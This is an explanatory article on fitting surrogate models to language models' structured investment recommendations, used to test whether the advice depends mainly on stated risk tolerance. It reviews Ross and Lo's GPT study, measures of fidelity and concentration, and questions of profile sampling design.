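# Surrogate models as a test of whether language models use one input feature or many in structured recommendations

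## What the test asks and how a surrogate model answers it

A surrogate model is a simple model that researchers fit to the inputs and outputs of a more complicated one to describe its behaviour. Researchers have recently fitted surrogates to large language models to find out which facts about a person affect the advice they get. For investment advice, the language model receives a description of a client (age, income, savings, debts and so on) and returns a portfolio, a list of investments with percentages that sum to 100. Researchers then use the surrogate to test whether those percentages depend on many of the facts or mainly on one.

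Advice can look personal without being so. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked several of OpenAI's GPT models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients. They call it heuristic collapse when a decision with many factors is reduced to a few dominant inputs. They argue that spot checks of individual answers will tend to miss this, because each recommendation may be fluent, plausible and coherent on its own.

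Suppose a language model recommends 90% equities (shares in companies) to a young client who describes herself as an aggressive investor, and adds a paragraph about her age, income and long horizon. An adviser who weighed all of those facts could have arrived at 90%, but so could a rule that responds only to the word "aggressive". The two would give different answers only for some other client, such as an equally aggressive one who is close to retirement, and even a close reading of the first answer can't show what the model would recommend to that client.

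The written rationale does not settle the matter either. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between pairs of options and name the attribute that mattered most. A simple statistical model of the choices predicted 80.4% of new ones correctly, but the attribute the language model named matched the one the statistical model identified as most important only about 61% of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from the statistical model, which is an approximation. Still, it is a reason to examine how the answers vary across many clients before trusting the rationale given for any one of them.

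### Terms and a small example

An attribute is one fact about the client as stated in the prompt, such as age or risk tolerance. A feature is one column in the table of numbers from which the surrogate learns. Age can be a single feature. Risk tolerance is a word, and Ross and Lo allow it four values, from conservative to aggressive. They convert such words by one-hot encoding, which creates a separate column of zeros and ones for each value, so this one attribute becomes four features. The number of inputs a language model "uses" can therefore depend on whether one counts attributes or features. A structured recommendation, unlike free-form advice, is an answer in a fixed format that a program can analyse as numbers or categories, such as portfolio percentages.

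Risk tolerance here means the client's stated willingness to take investment risk, and risk capacity means the client's financial ability to bear losses, given wealth, income, time horizon and need for cash. The industry uses these terms more loosely. *Know Your Risk Tolerance* (2024), from the American brokerage regulator FINRA, defines tolerance as the risk an investor is "willing and able" to accept, which includes capacity. *New Vistas in Risk Profiling*, from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, lists "capacity for loss" and "ability to bear loss" among several loose labels for capacity. CFA Institute's *Investment Risk Profiling* recommends that advisers assess risk-taking ability and attitudes to loss independently before reconciling them.

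Risk tolerance and risk capacity can conflict. Morningstar's *Risk Tolerance and Risk Capacity* describes prospective homebuyers who cope well with market swings but need their down payment within 12 months. Stocks lose money in about 20% of rolling 12-month periods, so these buyers have a low capacity for risk with that money. Ross and Lo's profiles list risk tolerance as a separate attribute, but an adviser would have to work out capacity from savings, debts, income, dependents and the investment timeline. A language model that responds only to the stated risk tolerance could therefore fail to account for capacity.

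In this invented example, a language model recommends the following shares of equities for four clients who differ only in risk tolerance and age.

| Risk tolerance | Age | Equities |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Young | 30% |
| Conservative | Old | 20% |
| Aggressive | Young | 90% |
| Aggressive | Old | 80% |

With so few clients, the pattern is visible by eye. Changing risk tolerance from conservative to aggressive raises the allocation by 60 points at either age, from 30% to 90% for the young clients and from 20% to 80% for the old ones. Changing age from young to old lowers it by 10 points at either risk tolerance, from 30% to 20% for the conservative clients and from 90% to 80% for the aggressive ones. Both attributes affect the allocation, but the effect of risk tolerance is six times as large.

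The comparison works because the researcher asked about all four combinations of age and risk tolerance. If the researcher had asked only about the conservative old client and the aggressive young one, the answers would have differed by 70 points, and the researcher could not have told how much of that difference came from each feature.

### From a set of answers to a surrogate

Real audits involve too many attributes for this kind of inspection. Ross and Lo's profiles vary ten, including education, marital status and number of dependents, and the 1,000 clients may not include any two that differ in only one attribute. The same logic still applies. The researcher writes profiles in which the attributes vary independently, gives each profile to the language model and records the answer. The researcher then fits a simple model that predicts the answers from the features, and inspects it for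 the importance of each feature, which measures how heavily the fitted model's predictions depend on that feature.

The procedure can also be used outside finance. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated 20,000 patients described by 20 risk factors, asked three language models for each patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and fitted a linear regression to the replies.

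A linear regression predicts each answer as a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. For the four clients, let $A$ be 1 if the client is aggressive and 0 if conservative, and let $O$ be 1 if the client is old and 0 if young. The regression is then

$$\hat{y} = 30 + 60A - 10O$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted percentage in equities. The formula returns all four allocations exactly, and its weights are the 60 and 10 points already found by eye. Other surrogates, such as decision trees, divide the clients into groups and predict an average for each group. Turning a fitted model of either sort into importances takes a further choice of measure, and the available measures need not agree.

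The surrogate model is fitted to predict the language model's answer, regardless of whether the advice is good. This is useful in a field where competent advisers disagree about the right portfolio. Ross and Lo note that they can study how the recommended allocation varies with a client's circumstances without knowing the correct allocation for any client. They also assume that a suitable rule should not depend almost entirely on a single input, which is a claim about good advice and needs a separate argument.

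### How closely the surrogate follows the answers

Importances are worth reading only if the surrogate behaves like the language model. The degree to which it does so is its fidelity, and the usual measure is $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the language model's answer for profile $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average answer. The numerator is the sum of the surrogate's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from predicting the average answer for every profile. An $R^2$ of 1 means the surrogate predicts every answer exactly, and 0 means it does no better than predicting the average.

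The regression above fits all four clients exactly, so its $R^2$ is 1. If the researcher had left age out, the best surrogate would predict 25% for both conservative clients and 85% for both aggressive ones. It would miss each answer by 5 points, for a total squared error of 4 × 25 = 100. The average answer is 55%, and the squared distances from it are 625, 1,225, 1,225 and 625, which sum to 3,700. $R^2$ would therefore be 1 − 100/3,700, or about 0.97. This surrogate would reproduce nearly all the variation in the answers even though it omits age, which shifts every answer by 10 points. A surrogate can therefore have high fidelity and still omit an attribute that the language model uses.

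A second difficulty is that a flexible surrogate can reach a high $R^2$ by memorising the profiles it was fitted to. Cross-validation guards against this. The researcher splits the profiles into several equal parts, fits the surrogate on all but one, scores it on the part held back, and repeats until each part has been held back once. Ross and Lo use five parts and average the scores. They also require high fidelity before any further analysis, because a surrogate with a low $R^2$ has failed to capture the rule behind the answers, which makes its feature importances an unreliable description of the language model.

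Choosing a surrogate requires weighing fidelity against readability, because a more faithful surrogate is often more complicated, and past some point it becomes as hard to read as the system it was meant to explain.

### One surrogate for everyone, or one for each answer

The surrogates described so far are global, meaning that a single model covers the whole population of answers. The methods that made surrogates popular in machine learning are local and explain one prediction at a time. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many small changes to one input, records how the output responds, and fits a simple model that gives the most weight to the variants closest to the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between one prediction and the average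 prediction among the features. Each feature's share is its average contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

Local methods suit a client who wants to know why she received this portfolio. They are less direct for testing whether a language model generally relies on one attribute because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature that matters globally may not matter near a given case, and vice versa. A global surrogate addresses the general question directly, but it has to fit everywhere at once. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) notes that a linear model may struggle to approximate a complex system across its whole range yet do well within the right region. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) adds that a global surrogate may smooth away distinct regimes, or groups of cases where the system follows different rules.

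This smoothing can happen even with four clients. Suppose the language model had recommended 25% equities to both conservative clients, 95% to the aggressive young one and 75% to the aggressive old one. Age would then make no difference for conservative clients and a 20-point difference for aggressive ones. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one attribute depends on the value of another. Fitting the same kind of regression to these answers again gives $30 + 60A - 10O$. The 10-point age effect is the average of 0 and 20, and does not match the actual effect for any of the four clients. $R^2$ is still about 0.97, so the usual fidelity check would do little to reveal the problem. A surrogate that allowed for the interaction, by adding a column for clients who are both aggressive and old, would recover the difference.

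### The same method applied to people

Psychologists fitted models of this sort to human judges long before language models existed. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace the practice to a 1955 paper in which Hammond, an American psychologist, proposed studying the clinician as an instrument. Hammond drew on a study in which ten clinicians had estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests. He fitted a regression to each clinician's estimates for 39 of the patients and used it to predict the same clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual estimates was 0.85. This was effectively cross-validation, and the work was a precursor of what psychologists now call policy capturing, which infers a judge's weights by regressing the judgements on the facts shown.

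Many studies followed. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) reviewed 78 papers from 1954 to 2006, covering almost 320,000 individual judgements, and included only studies with a true outcome to compare with the judgements. Many policy-capturing studies have no such outcome, and neither do audits of investment advice. The method has since been applied to language models under the same name. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) uses it to compare the weights behind a language model's decisions with those behind an organisation's past decisions, because the two may reach the same decisions while weighting the facts differently.

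Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, warned that a model might predict a judge perfectly without describing how the judge thinks. He modelled judgements as weighted sums of the available information, and imagined a judge whose ratings equal $X + Y$, where $X$ and $Y$ are two scores. The formula $\sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$ gives the same ratings for any positive scores, so no number of ratings could reveal which calculation, if either, the judge made. Hoffman called such models paramorphic, a term from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite share a chemical formula but differ in crystal structure. Similarly, the 60 points that a surrogate assigns to risk tolerance describe how the recommendations change from client to client, but not what computation inside the language model produces the change.

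## The study of investment advice from GPT models

Ross and Lo, both at MIT, chose to study investment advice because the law already sets expectations for it. Suitability standards, the rules that govern investment recommendations, require an adviser to reason about the client's circumstances as a whole. Ross and Lo wanted to know whether language models do this or show heuristic collapse, in which their advice follows only one or two prominent facts.

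Ross and Lo presented an earlier version of the study on 27 April 2026 at a financial AI workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. That version covered only GPT-4o, and in its abstract they report that language models "act as decision trees" when recommending investments. The full paper adds three models from the GPT-5.4 family, which OpenAI launched on 5 March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*).

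### Clients, products and prompts

Each of the 1,000 invented clients has an age between 25 and 75, an annual income between $15,000 and $920,000, savings up to $8.2 million, debts up to $2 million and at most five dependents. Risk tolerance, investment experience, investment timeline, education and marital status each take four or five values. Ross and Lo drew the combinations by Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the range of every attribute while keeping the attributes nearly unrelated. No two of the five numerical attributes have a correlation above 0.07.

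The paper's table of client characteristics lists these ten attributes, but it seems to be incomplete. It omits an education goal, a retirement goal, liquid assets and a savings rate, each of which is the most important feature in at least one surrogate. Either the profiles also contained these facts or Ross and Lo computed them from other entries. The difference matters because liquid assets, for instance, could be closely related to total savings, and the paper does not report the correlation between the two.

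Ross and Lo gave the language model the same menu of 20 products for every client. The menu included savings accounts, Treasury bonds, corporate bonds, stock index funds, real estate trusts, gold, cryptocurrency and a 529 plan, an American account for education savings. Using a common menu meant that differences in product knowledge would not distort the comparison between clients. Ross and Lo instructed the model to act as an experienced financial adviser, choose products from the menu for the client and allocate percentages that sum to 100. They enforced a fixed format with a percentage and a reason for each product, plus a rationale for the whole portfolio.

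Ross and Lo tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. They used one developer's models to keep training methods and tool handling roughly constant, so that capability would be the main difference between the models. Each model answered once without tools and once under an instruction to search the web for interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions. Ross and Lo had to require the search because the language model rarely searched otherwise. It searched for none of the profiles when search was merely available, 0.7% when search was encouraged, and 99.9% when it was required.

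Ross and Lo then combined the 20 percentages into seven asset classes, such as equities and fixed income (bonds), and fitted a separate surrogate to each class. With four language models and two conditions, this made 56 possible surrogates. For each one, they tried random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and ridge regressions, linear regressions with a penalty on large weights. They kept whichever predicted held-out answers better.

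For each surrogate, Ross and Lo divided each feature's importance by the total for all features to get its importance share. Feature concentration (FC) is the sum of the squared shares, which ranges from $1/k$ when $k$ features matter equally to 1 when a single feature has all the importance. They diagnose heuristic collapse when $R^2$ and FC are both high. They take a high $R^2$ with a low FC as a sign that the language model combines many facts about the client. A low $R^2$ means that no simple rule in the measured features describes the answers, whatever the FC. They set no numerical cut-off for "high" on either measure.

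### Results without web search

The surrogate for GPT-4o's equity allocations is the most concentrated, with an FC of 0.780 and an $R^2$ of 0.882. Risk tolerance has 88.2% of the importance (the match with $R^2$ is a coincidence). Squaring that share gives 0.778, which is nearly the whole FC, so the remaining 11.8% must be spread thinly across the other features. The GPT-4o surrogates for tax-advantaged accounts (FC 0.704, $R^2$ 0.843) and for cash and savings (FC 0.683, $R^2$ 0.827) are almost as concentrated.

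The table below lists each surrogate's most important feature and its importance share in percent, first without web search and then with it. "Risk" stands for risk tolerance, and a dash marks the two surrogates for which Ross and Lo list no leading feature.

| Asset class | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equities | Risk 88.2 → 80.8 | Risk 55.3 → 51.1 | Risk 53.5 → 62.5 | Risk 68.9 → 61.8 |
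| Fixed income | Risk 74.4 → 75.0 | Risk 51.9 → 43.1 | Risk 38.9 → 45.5 | Risk 57.6 → 54.4 |
| Cash and savings | Risk 82.4 → 42.1 | Liquid assets 29.8 → 47.7 | Risk 22.9 → 26.6 | Risk 36.5 → 31.7 |
| Tax-advantaged accounts | Education goal 83.8 → 60.7 | Education goal 72.5 → 61.4 | Education goal 70.2 → 51.3 | Education goal 44.7 → 20.3 |
| Real estate | Risk 51.6 → 49.3 | Risk 32.5 → 40.8 | Risk 21.9 → 36.1 | Risk 60.0 → 42.1 |
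| Alternatives | Risk 37.3 → 28.1 | Liquid assets 21.5 → 21.3 | – → Liquid assets 17.9 | – → Savings rate 15.6 |
| Target-date funds | Risk 26.1 → 38.5 | Retirement goal 20.0 → Liquid assets 17.8 | Retirement goal 37.9 → 24.1 | Risk 17.5 → Savings rate 20.2 |

Ross and Lo describe the main pattern as a simple rule in which aggressive clients receive equities and conservative clients receive bonds. Age and investment timeline are secondary factors, and income contributes very little. For GPT-4o, risk tolerance is the most influential feature in every asset class except tax-advantaged accounts. For GPT-5.4 without web search, it is the most influential in only three of the seven asset classes.

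An education goal is the most important feature for tax-advantaged accounts in all four language models, with and without search. This class naturally includes 529 plans, which clients have little reason to hold unless they are saving for a child's education. An FC of 0.704 may therefore be roughly what competent advice would produce here, yet Ross and Lo list it among the highest instances of heuristic use. FC does not distinguish sensible dependence on one fact from careless dependence, so a high value counts as a fault only with a further argument about the attribute.

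GPT-5.4's cash allocations raise a different problem for the paper's conclusions. Ross and Lo write that language models focus almost entirely on a client's willingness to take risk and neglect the client's capacity to take it. But liquid assets are part of that capacity, and they have the largest share for cash in GPT-5.4, ahead of risk tolerance. The share is only 29.8%, but it shows that the strongest model in the study does respond to capacity when allocating cash.

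The paper's headline figure also needs a correction. Ross and Lo state in the main text that risk tolerance accounts for 57–88% of predictive weight across most models, but the figures in their appendix support that range for only two of the four. For equities and fixed income, the shares are 88.2% and 74.4% in GPT-4o and 68.9% and 57.6% in Nano, which together span the stated range almost exactly. They are 55.3% and 51.9% in GPT-5.4 and 53.5% and 38.9% in Mini, all below that range. In other asset classes, risk tolerance can be the leading feature with a share as low as 17.5%.

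Without web search, between 89% and 100% of the recommended percentages were multiples of five, depending on the model, compared with about 20% if they were spread evenly over whole numbers. GPT-4o gave only multiples of five. Answers this coarse can hide a small effect. For example, if a client's extra dependents justified two percentage points less in equities, the recommendation might not change.

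### Does a more capable model rely on more facts?

Ross and Lo conclude that model scale alone does not resolve heuristic collapse. Their results support this in the narrow sense that risk tolerance has more than half of the importance for equities even in GPT-5.4. But the top feature's share for equities is much smaller in GPT-5.4 (55.3%) than in GPT-4o (88.2%). GPT-5.4's FC would be about 0.31 if many features each held a small part of the remaining 44.7%, and about 0.51 if a single feature held all of it, both far below GPT-4o's 0.780.

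The same difference appears across the asset classes. Without web search, one feature accounts for more than half the importance in five of seven classes for GPT-4o, three for GPT-5.4, three for Nano and two for Mini. Ross and Lo acknowledge that the GPT-5.4 family shows less heuristic collapse overall and that GPT-5.4 spreads its reliance more widely. In their discussion, however, they describe language models in general as driven primarily by a single input and largely insensitive to the rest, which fits GPT-4o much better than GPT-5.4.

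These results don't isolate the effect of scale, because GPT-4o is from an older generation and differs from GPT-5.4 in many ways besides size. Comparing models within the GPT-5.4 family is cleaner. OpenAI describes Nano as the smallest and cheapest version, and reports scores of 82.8% for Nano, 88.0% for Mini and 93.0% for GPT-5.4 on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. For equity, the share of risk tolerance is 68.9% for Nano, 53.5% for Mini and 55.3% for GPT-5.4, so concentration drops between Nano and Mini and then stays about level. For fixed income, it drops from 57.6% to 38.9% and then rises to 51.9%. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these figures don't show a steady improvement with capability.

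In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) collected portfolios from 32 language models for 64 investor profiles and found that larger models were more sensitive to investor characteristics than smaller ones. Ross and Lo cite this work as evidence of the same reliance on risk tolerance, although Fieberg and colleagues judged the advice generally suitable. The profiles differed in risk preferences, home country, sustainability preferences, gender and investment experience, but not in age, income or savings, so the larger models may not be more sensitive to the facts that determine risk capacity.

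The most concentrated results in Ross and Lo's study also come from GPT-4o, which few people were still consulting by the time of the workshop. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but keep it available to software developers.

### The effect of web search on concentration

Ross and Lo report that requiring web search partially reduces heuristic collapse. In GPT-4o, FC falls by 65% for cash and savings and by 45% for tax-advantaged accounts, but barely changes for fixed income. They report a 16% rise for equities.

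That last figure can't be right if the appendix is correct. The importance shares add up to 1 and FC is the sum of their squares, so FC can't exceed the largest share. With web search, the largest share for GPT-4o equities is 80.8%, which limits FC to 0.808. A 16% rise from 0.780 would bring FC to about 0.905. A 16% fall would bring it to 0.655, which fits the appendix because the largest share alone contributes 0.653 (0.808 squared). The sign is most likely wrong, in which case web search reduced concentration for equities too, though by much less than for cash.

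The smaller models show no common pattern. In Nano, risk tolerance's share falls for equities, fixed income, cash and real estate. In Mini, it rises for all four, from 53.5% to 62.5% for equities and from 21.9% to 36.1% for real estate. In GPT-5.4, risk tolerance's share for equities falls by about four percentage points, and liquid assets become considerably more important for cash.

Even the large reductions in FC for GPT-4o are hard to interpret, because $R^2$ also falls in most asset classes. Ross and Lo infer that a language model with web search draws on a broader set of client characteristics. But they also hold that FC becomes less reliable as $R^2$ declines, and web search could lower both measures just by making the answers noisier.

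### Diversified portfolios and similar clients

Ross and Lo also measured the portfolios without a surrogate. For diversification they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared portfolio weights. Lower values mean more diversification. A portfolio divided equally among five products scores 0.20, and one divided equally among all 20 scores 0.05. FC applies the same formula to importance shares.

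For similarity between clients they used the weighted Jaccard index. For two clients $p$ and $q$, with $w_{p,i}$ and $w_{q,i}$ as the weights of product $i$ in their portfolios,

$$J(p,q) = \frac{\sum_i \min(w_{p,i},\, w_{q,i})}{\sum_i \max(w_{p,i},\, w_{q,i})}$$

Suppose one client holds 60% in a stock fund and 40% in a bond fund, and another holds the reverse. The smaller weights for each fund sum to 80% and the larger to 120%, and dividing the first sum by the second gives a similarity of 0.67. Identical portfolios score 1, and portfolios with no product in common score 0. Ross and Lo average this similarity over every pair of clients and treat a lower average as a sign of more personal advice.

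| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio concentration without search | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Change with search | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Similarity between clients without search | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Change with search | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.09 |

Web search made all four models' portfolios more diversified, though only slightly for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, roughly equivalent to going from five equal holdings to between seven and eight. In the GPT-5.4 family, search also made clients' portfolios more alike. GPT-5.4's average similarity rose from 0.36 to 0.43. Two portfolios with a similarity of 0.36 have about 53% of their money in the same products, compared with about 60% at 0.43. Ross and Lo suggest that search results lead these models towards a common set of current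 products. In the workshop version, they called this combination of better diversification and more uniform advice a diversification paradox.

GPT-4o has the highest FC in the study and the lowest similarity between clients. Its advice is therefore the least personal of the four models by FC and the most personal by similarity. The two results are compatible because similarity depends on how much the portfolios differ, while FC depends on which facts account for the differences. For example, a language model could recommend four portfolios with no products in common, one for each level of risk tolerance, and ignore everything else about the client. The levels are about equally frequent among the 1,000 clients, so about a quarter of all pairs would receive identical portfolios and the rest would share nothing. The average similarity would be 0.25, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.26, even though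 the advice used only one fact about each client.

Portfolios would also be less similar if a language model chose arbitrarily between near-substitutes. A model that picked at random between an S&P 500 fund and a total stock market fund would give different portfolios to clients with identical needs. This difference would not show up in the surrogates, because both funds count as equities. Low similarity is therefore weak evidence of personal advice unless other evidence shows that the differences depend on the clients' circumstances.

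### How judges rated the rationales

Ross and Lo also examined whether web search improved the written explanations. For 100 clients per model, they used two other language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare the explanations written with and without search on market grounding (references to current rates or economic conditions), specificity, relevance to the client's profile, and depth. Agreement between the two was moderate, with an average kappa between 0.44 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

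For GPT-4o, the judges mostly preferred the rationales written without search, which won 51% of comparisons on specificity and 62% on both profile relevance and depth. Ross and Lo also count market grounding as a failure because the rationales with search won only 10% of those comparisons. But the other 90% were ties, so the rationales with search never lost on market grounding.

Ties also affect how the newer models' win rates should be interpreted. Ross and Lo describe consistent improvement on all four criteria in GPT-5.4 and inconsistent improvement in Mini and Nano, where some win rates are below 50%. But GPT-5.4's win rate on profile relevance is only 37%, lower than Mini's 45% and Nano's 87%. For each model, most of the remaining comparisons were ties. None of the three models lost more than 13% of its comparisons on any criterion, so search improved the rationales of all three on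 balance.

Ross and Lo hypothesize that the search requirement displaces what GPT-4o learned in training, whereas the newer models can combine search with what they learned. This fits poorly with their reading of the FC results. Search reduced concentration most in GPT-4o, supposedly because the model began to draw on more facts about the client, yet its rationales became less relevant to the client in most comparisons. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because a rationale may not reflect what moved the percentages, but they make it harder to accept the fall in FC as evidence of more personal advice.

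### A diagnosis without a correct portfolio

Ross and Lo argue that a single input should not closely approximate the correct rule for turning a client's profile into a portfolio, whatever that rule is. If a single input does closely approximate a language model's rule, then on their argument the model's rule is inadequate. They never compare a recommendation with a correct one, because any benchmark would rest on contested assumptions about expected returns, the correlations between investments and people's aversion to risk.

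The argument depends on how much one can infer from an approximate match. Suitability standards require an adviser to consider several facts, but they do not require each fact to produce a similar amount of variation across a population of invented clients. In the earlier example of four clients, age shifted every allocation by 10 points, yet risk tolerance alone predicted the answers with an $R^2$ of 0.97. A rule can therefore use a second fact for every client and still fail Ross and Lo's criterion. To show that such a rule is inadequate, one would need to establish that 10 points is too small a response to age, which requires some view of the right response. Ross and Lo offer part of such a view when they argue that suitability covers capacity as well as willingness to take risk, and that a client's stated risk tolerance is a noisy measure of her real preferences.

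Besides warning about surrogates that fit poorly, the paper leaves open whether the pattern is specific to finance. It recommends that future research cover other developers' models, fine-tuning and additional tools, and conversations in which the language model asks the client questions before giving advice. It also calls for tests on realistic clients, drawn for example from the Survey of Consumer Finances, a large American household survey.

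Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) have since addressed two of these points in *Same Person, Different Advice*. They asked seven newer language models from five providers what share of financial assets each of 800 real households from that survey should hold in stocks. Each household had answered the same risk question in 2007 and 2009, and the researchers changed only that answer in the profile. Where the two answers differed, the recommended share moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points. The strong response to stated risk tolerance is therefore not limited to OpenAI's models or to invented clients.

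## Designing the client profiles and collecting the recommendations

Before fitting a surrogate, a researcher has to choose which clients to describe and how to describe them. Later analysis cannot fully correct a mistake in either choice.

### Latin hypercube sampling

Ross and Lo chose their clients by Latin hypercube sampling. *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (McKay, Beckman and Conover, 1979) proposed this method for choosing the inputs to computer simulations. To create five clients who differ in age and savings, a researcher divides the range of each attribute into five equal bands and draws one random value from each band. If ages range from 25 to 75 and savings from $0 to $500,000, the ages might be 31, 38, 52, 57 and 70, and the savings $40,000, $170,000, $220,000, $390,000 and $450,000. The researcher then shuffles the savings and pairs them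 with the ages.

| Client | Age | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | $170,000 |
| 2 | 38 | $450,000 |
| 3 | 52 | $220,000 |
| 4 | 57 | $40,000 |
| 5 | 70 | $390,000 |

Each age band and each savings band now contains exactly one client, whereas simple random sampling could by chance leave out everyone over 60. Each additional attribute requires only another shuffled list, so the number of clients need not grow.

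The correlation between age and savings in this sample is 0.04. A different shuffle could have left the savings in ascending order, which would also be a valid Latin hypercube but with a correlation of 0.96. With 1,000 clients, a correlation that high is practically impossible by chance, and chance correlations are typically around 0.03. The correlations Ross and Lo publish are about this size.

Their profiles depart from the textbook method in one respect. Across the 1,000 clients, age takes only 11 different values, income 8, savings 15 and debt 13, whereas the procedure above would give nearly every client a different income. This makes the profiles closer to a random sample from a grid.

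### Factorial designs

A full factorial design uses every combination of the chosen levels. The four invented clients in the first section, with two levels of risk tolerance and two of age, were a small example. The number of combinations grows quickly. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (Agliata and Hasso, 2026) gives nine attributes two to four levels each, which makes 17,496 possible investors. The ten attributes that Ross and Lo list would make about 165 million.

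Researchers therefore use a fraction of the grid. In the textbook version they pick the fraction by a rule that keeps the attributes exactly uncorrelated. With two levels each of risk tolerance, age and income, there are eight possible clients, and these four would do:

- aggressive, old, high income
- aggressive, young, low income
- conservative, old, low income
- conservative, young, high income

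The four clients cover all four combinations of any two attributes, so a regression can estimate three effects from them. But only the aggressive old client and the conservative young client have high incomes. If the language model reduces equities for old clients only when they are aggressive, the regression will attribute part of that interaction to income.

Agliata and Hasso instead drew 1,000 profiles at random from their grid and sent each one five times to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. A large random draw avoids this exact overlap but introduces small chance correlations. Their grid is also coarse, with investors aged only 28, 45 or 62. Claude became much more cautious between 45 and 62, but a design would need more ages, perhaps 11, to show whether that change begins at 50 or at 60.

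### When two attributes move together

Suppose a language model follows the rule from the first section, in which an aggressive client gets 60 points more in equities than a conservative one and an old client gets 10 points less than a young one. The researcher tests it on 100 clients, but 45 of the 50 aggressive clients are young and 45 of the 50 conservative clients are old. The average recommendation is then 84% for young clients and 26% for old ones, a gap of 58 points, of which age accounts for only 10.

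A regression that includes both attributes can still find the right weights, because it compares young and old clients with the same risk tolerance. But it depends heavily on the ten clients who break the pattern, and any randomness in their answers makes the estimates less certain. With two features, correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by

$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between them. Here $r$ is 0.8 and the variance is 2.8 times what it would be with uncorrelated attributes. At 0.07, the highest correlation in Ross and Lo's matrix, the factor is 1.005, which is negligible. At 1, the two effects are inseparable.

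Even careful researchers can introduce such a correlation by accident. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five current language models to judge applications that differed only in the applicant's name. In a side test, two reworded prompts seemed to bias the models against Black applicants, with an effect of −0.32. But in the subsample used for that test, Black names appeared on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the other group. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the effect was −0.01.

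### Features computed from other features

Ross and Lo's correlation matrix covers only the five numerical attributes. It includes 10 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten attributes they list, and leaves out every pair involving risk tolerance. Independent sampling should keep the other 35 correlations small too, but it doesn't ensure this for the four leading features, such as liquid assets, that are missing from the table of client characteristics.

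If Ross and Lo calculated these features from other entries, they would have reintroduced the correlations that the sampling removed. Suppose, for instance, that liquid assets are savings minus debt. When savings and debt are independent, the correlation between liquid assets $L$ and savings $S$ is

$$r_{LS} = \frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_D^2}}$$

where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_D$ are the standard deviations of savings and debt. If the two vary equally, the correlation is 0.71. In these profiles the maximum savings are four times the maximum debt, and if the standard deviations have the same ratio, the correlation is 0.97. The variance factor is then 17, and the surrogate could hardly tell liquid assets from savings. A savings rate calculated from income would overlap with income in a similar way, and an education goal assigned only to clients with dependents would overlap with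 the number of dependents.

This could change the conclusion about heuristic collapse. A random forest can split on either of two nearly identical features, so one strong response to wealth may appear as two moderate ones, which lowers FC. If total savings account for some of the remaining importance in GPT-5.4's cash allocations, the model responds to wealth more strongly than the 29.8% share of liquid assets suggests. A correlation matrix of all the surrogate's input columns would resolve the question.

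The other possibility is that Ross and Lo listed these facts separately in the profiles and sampled them independently. The features would then be uncorrelated, but some clients would have millions in liquid assets and no savings.

### Clients who could hardly exist

Independent sampling produces contradictions of this kind because it makes a 25-year-old who earns $15,000 a year just as likely to have $8 million in savings as a 60-year-old who earns $920,000. If the levels of age and timeline are about equally common in Ross and Lo's sample, around 70 of their 1,000 clients are 65 or older and plan to invest for more than 30 years. The importances therefore describe how a language model responds across an artificial population, and they also depend on how widely the profiles vary each attribute.

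Egon Brunswik, the psychologist whose work inspired Hammond's studies of clinicians, objected to experiments of this sort in the 1940s and 1950s. He argued that researchers should sample situations, just as they sample people, from the population they want to generalise to. Dhami and Mumpower explain that Hammond took this to mean a task should have the same statistical properties as the real setting, including the correlations between the facts shown. In a 1987 study, Hammond and his colleagues asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 roads, and took most of the facts about each road from highway department records.

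Few researchers followed this advice, and Hammond admitted that he had not always done so himself. One reason is that somebody has to find out what the real correlations are. The other is that realistic correlations make it harder to tell which feature influenced a recommendation. Older people tend to have more savings and shorter horizons, so a realistic sample would bring back the problem of the 100 clients above.

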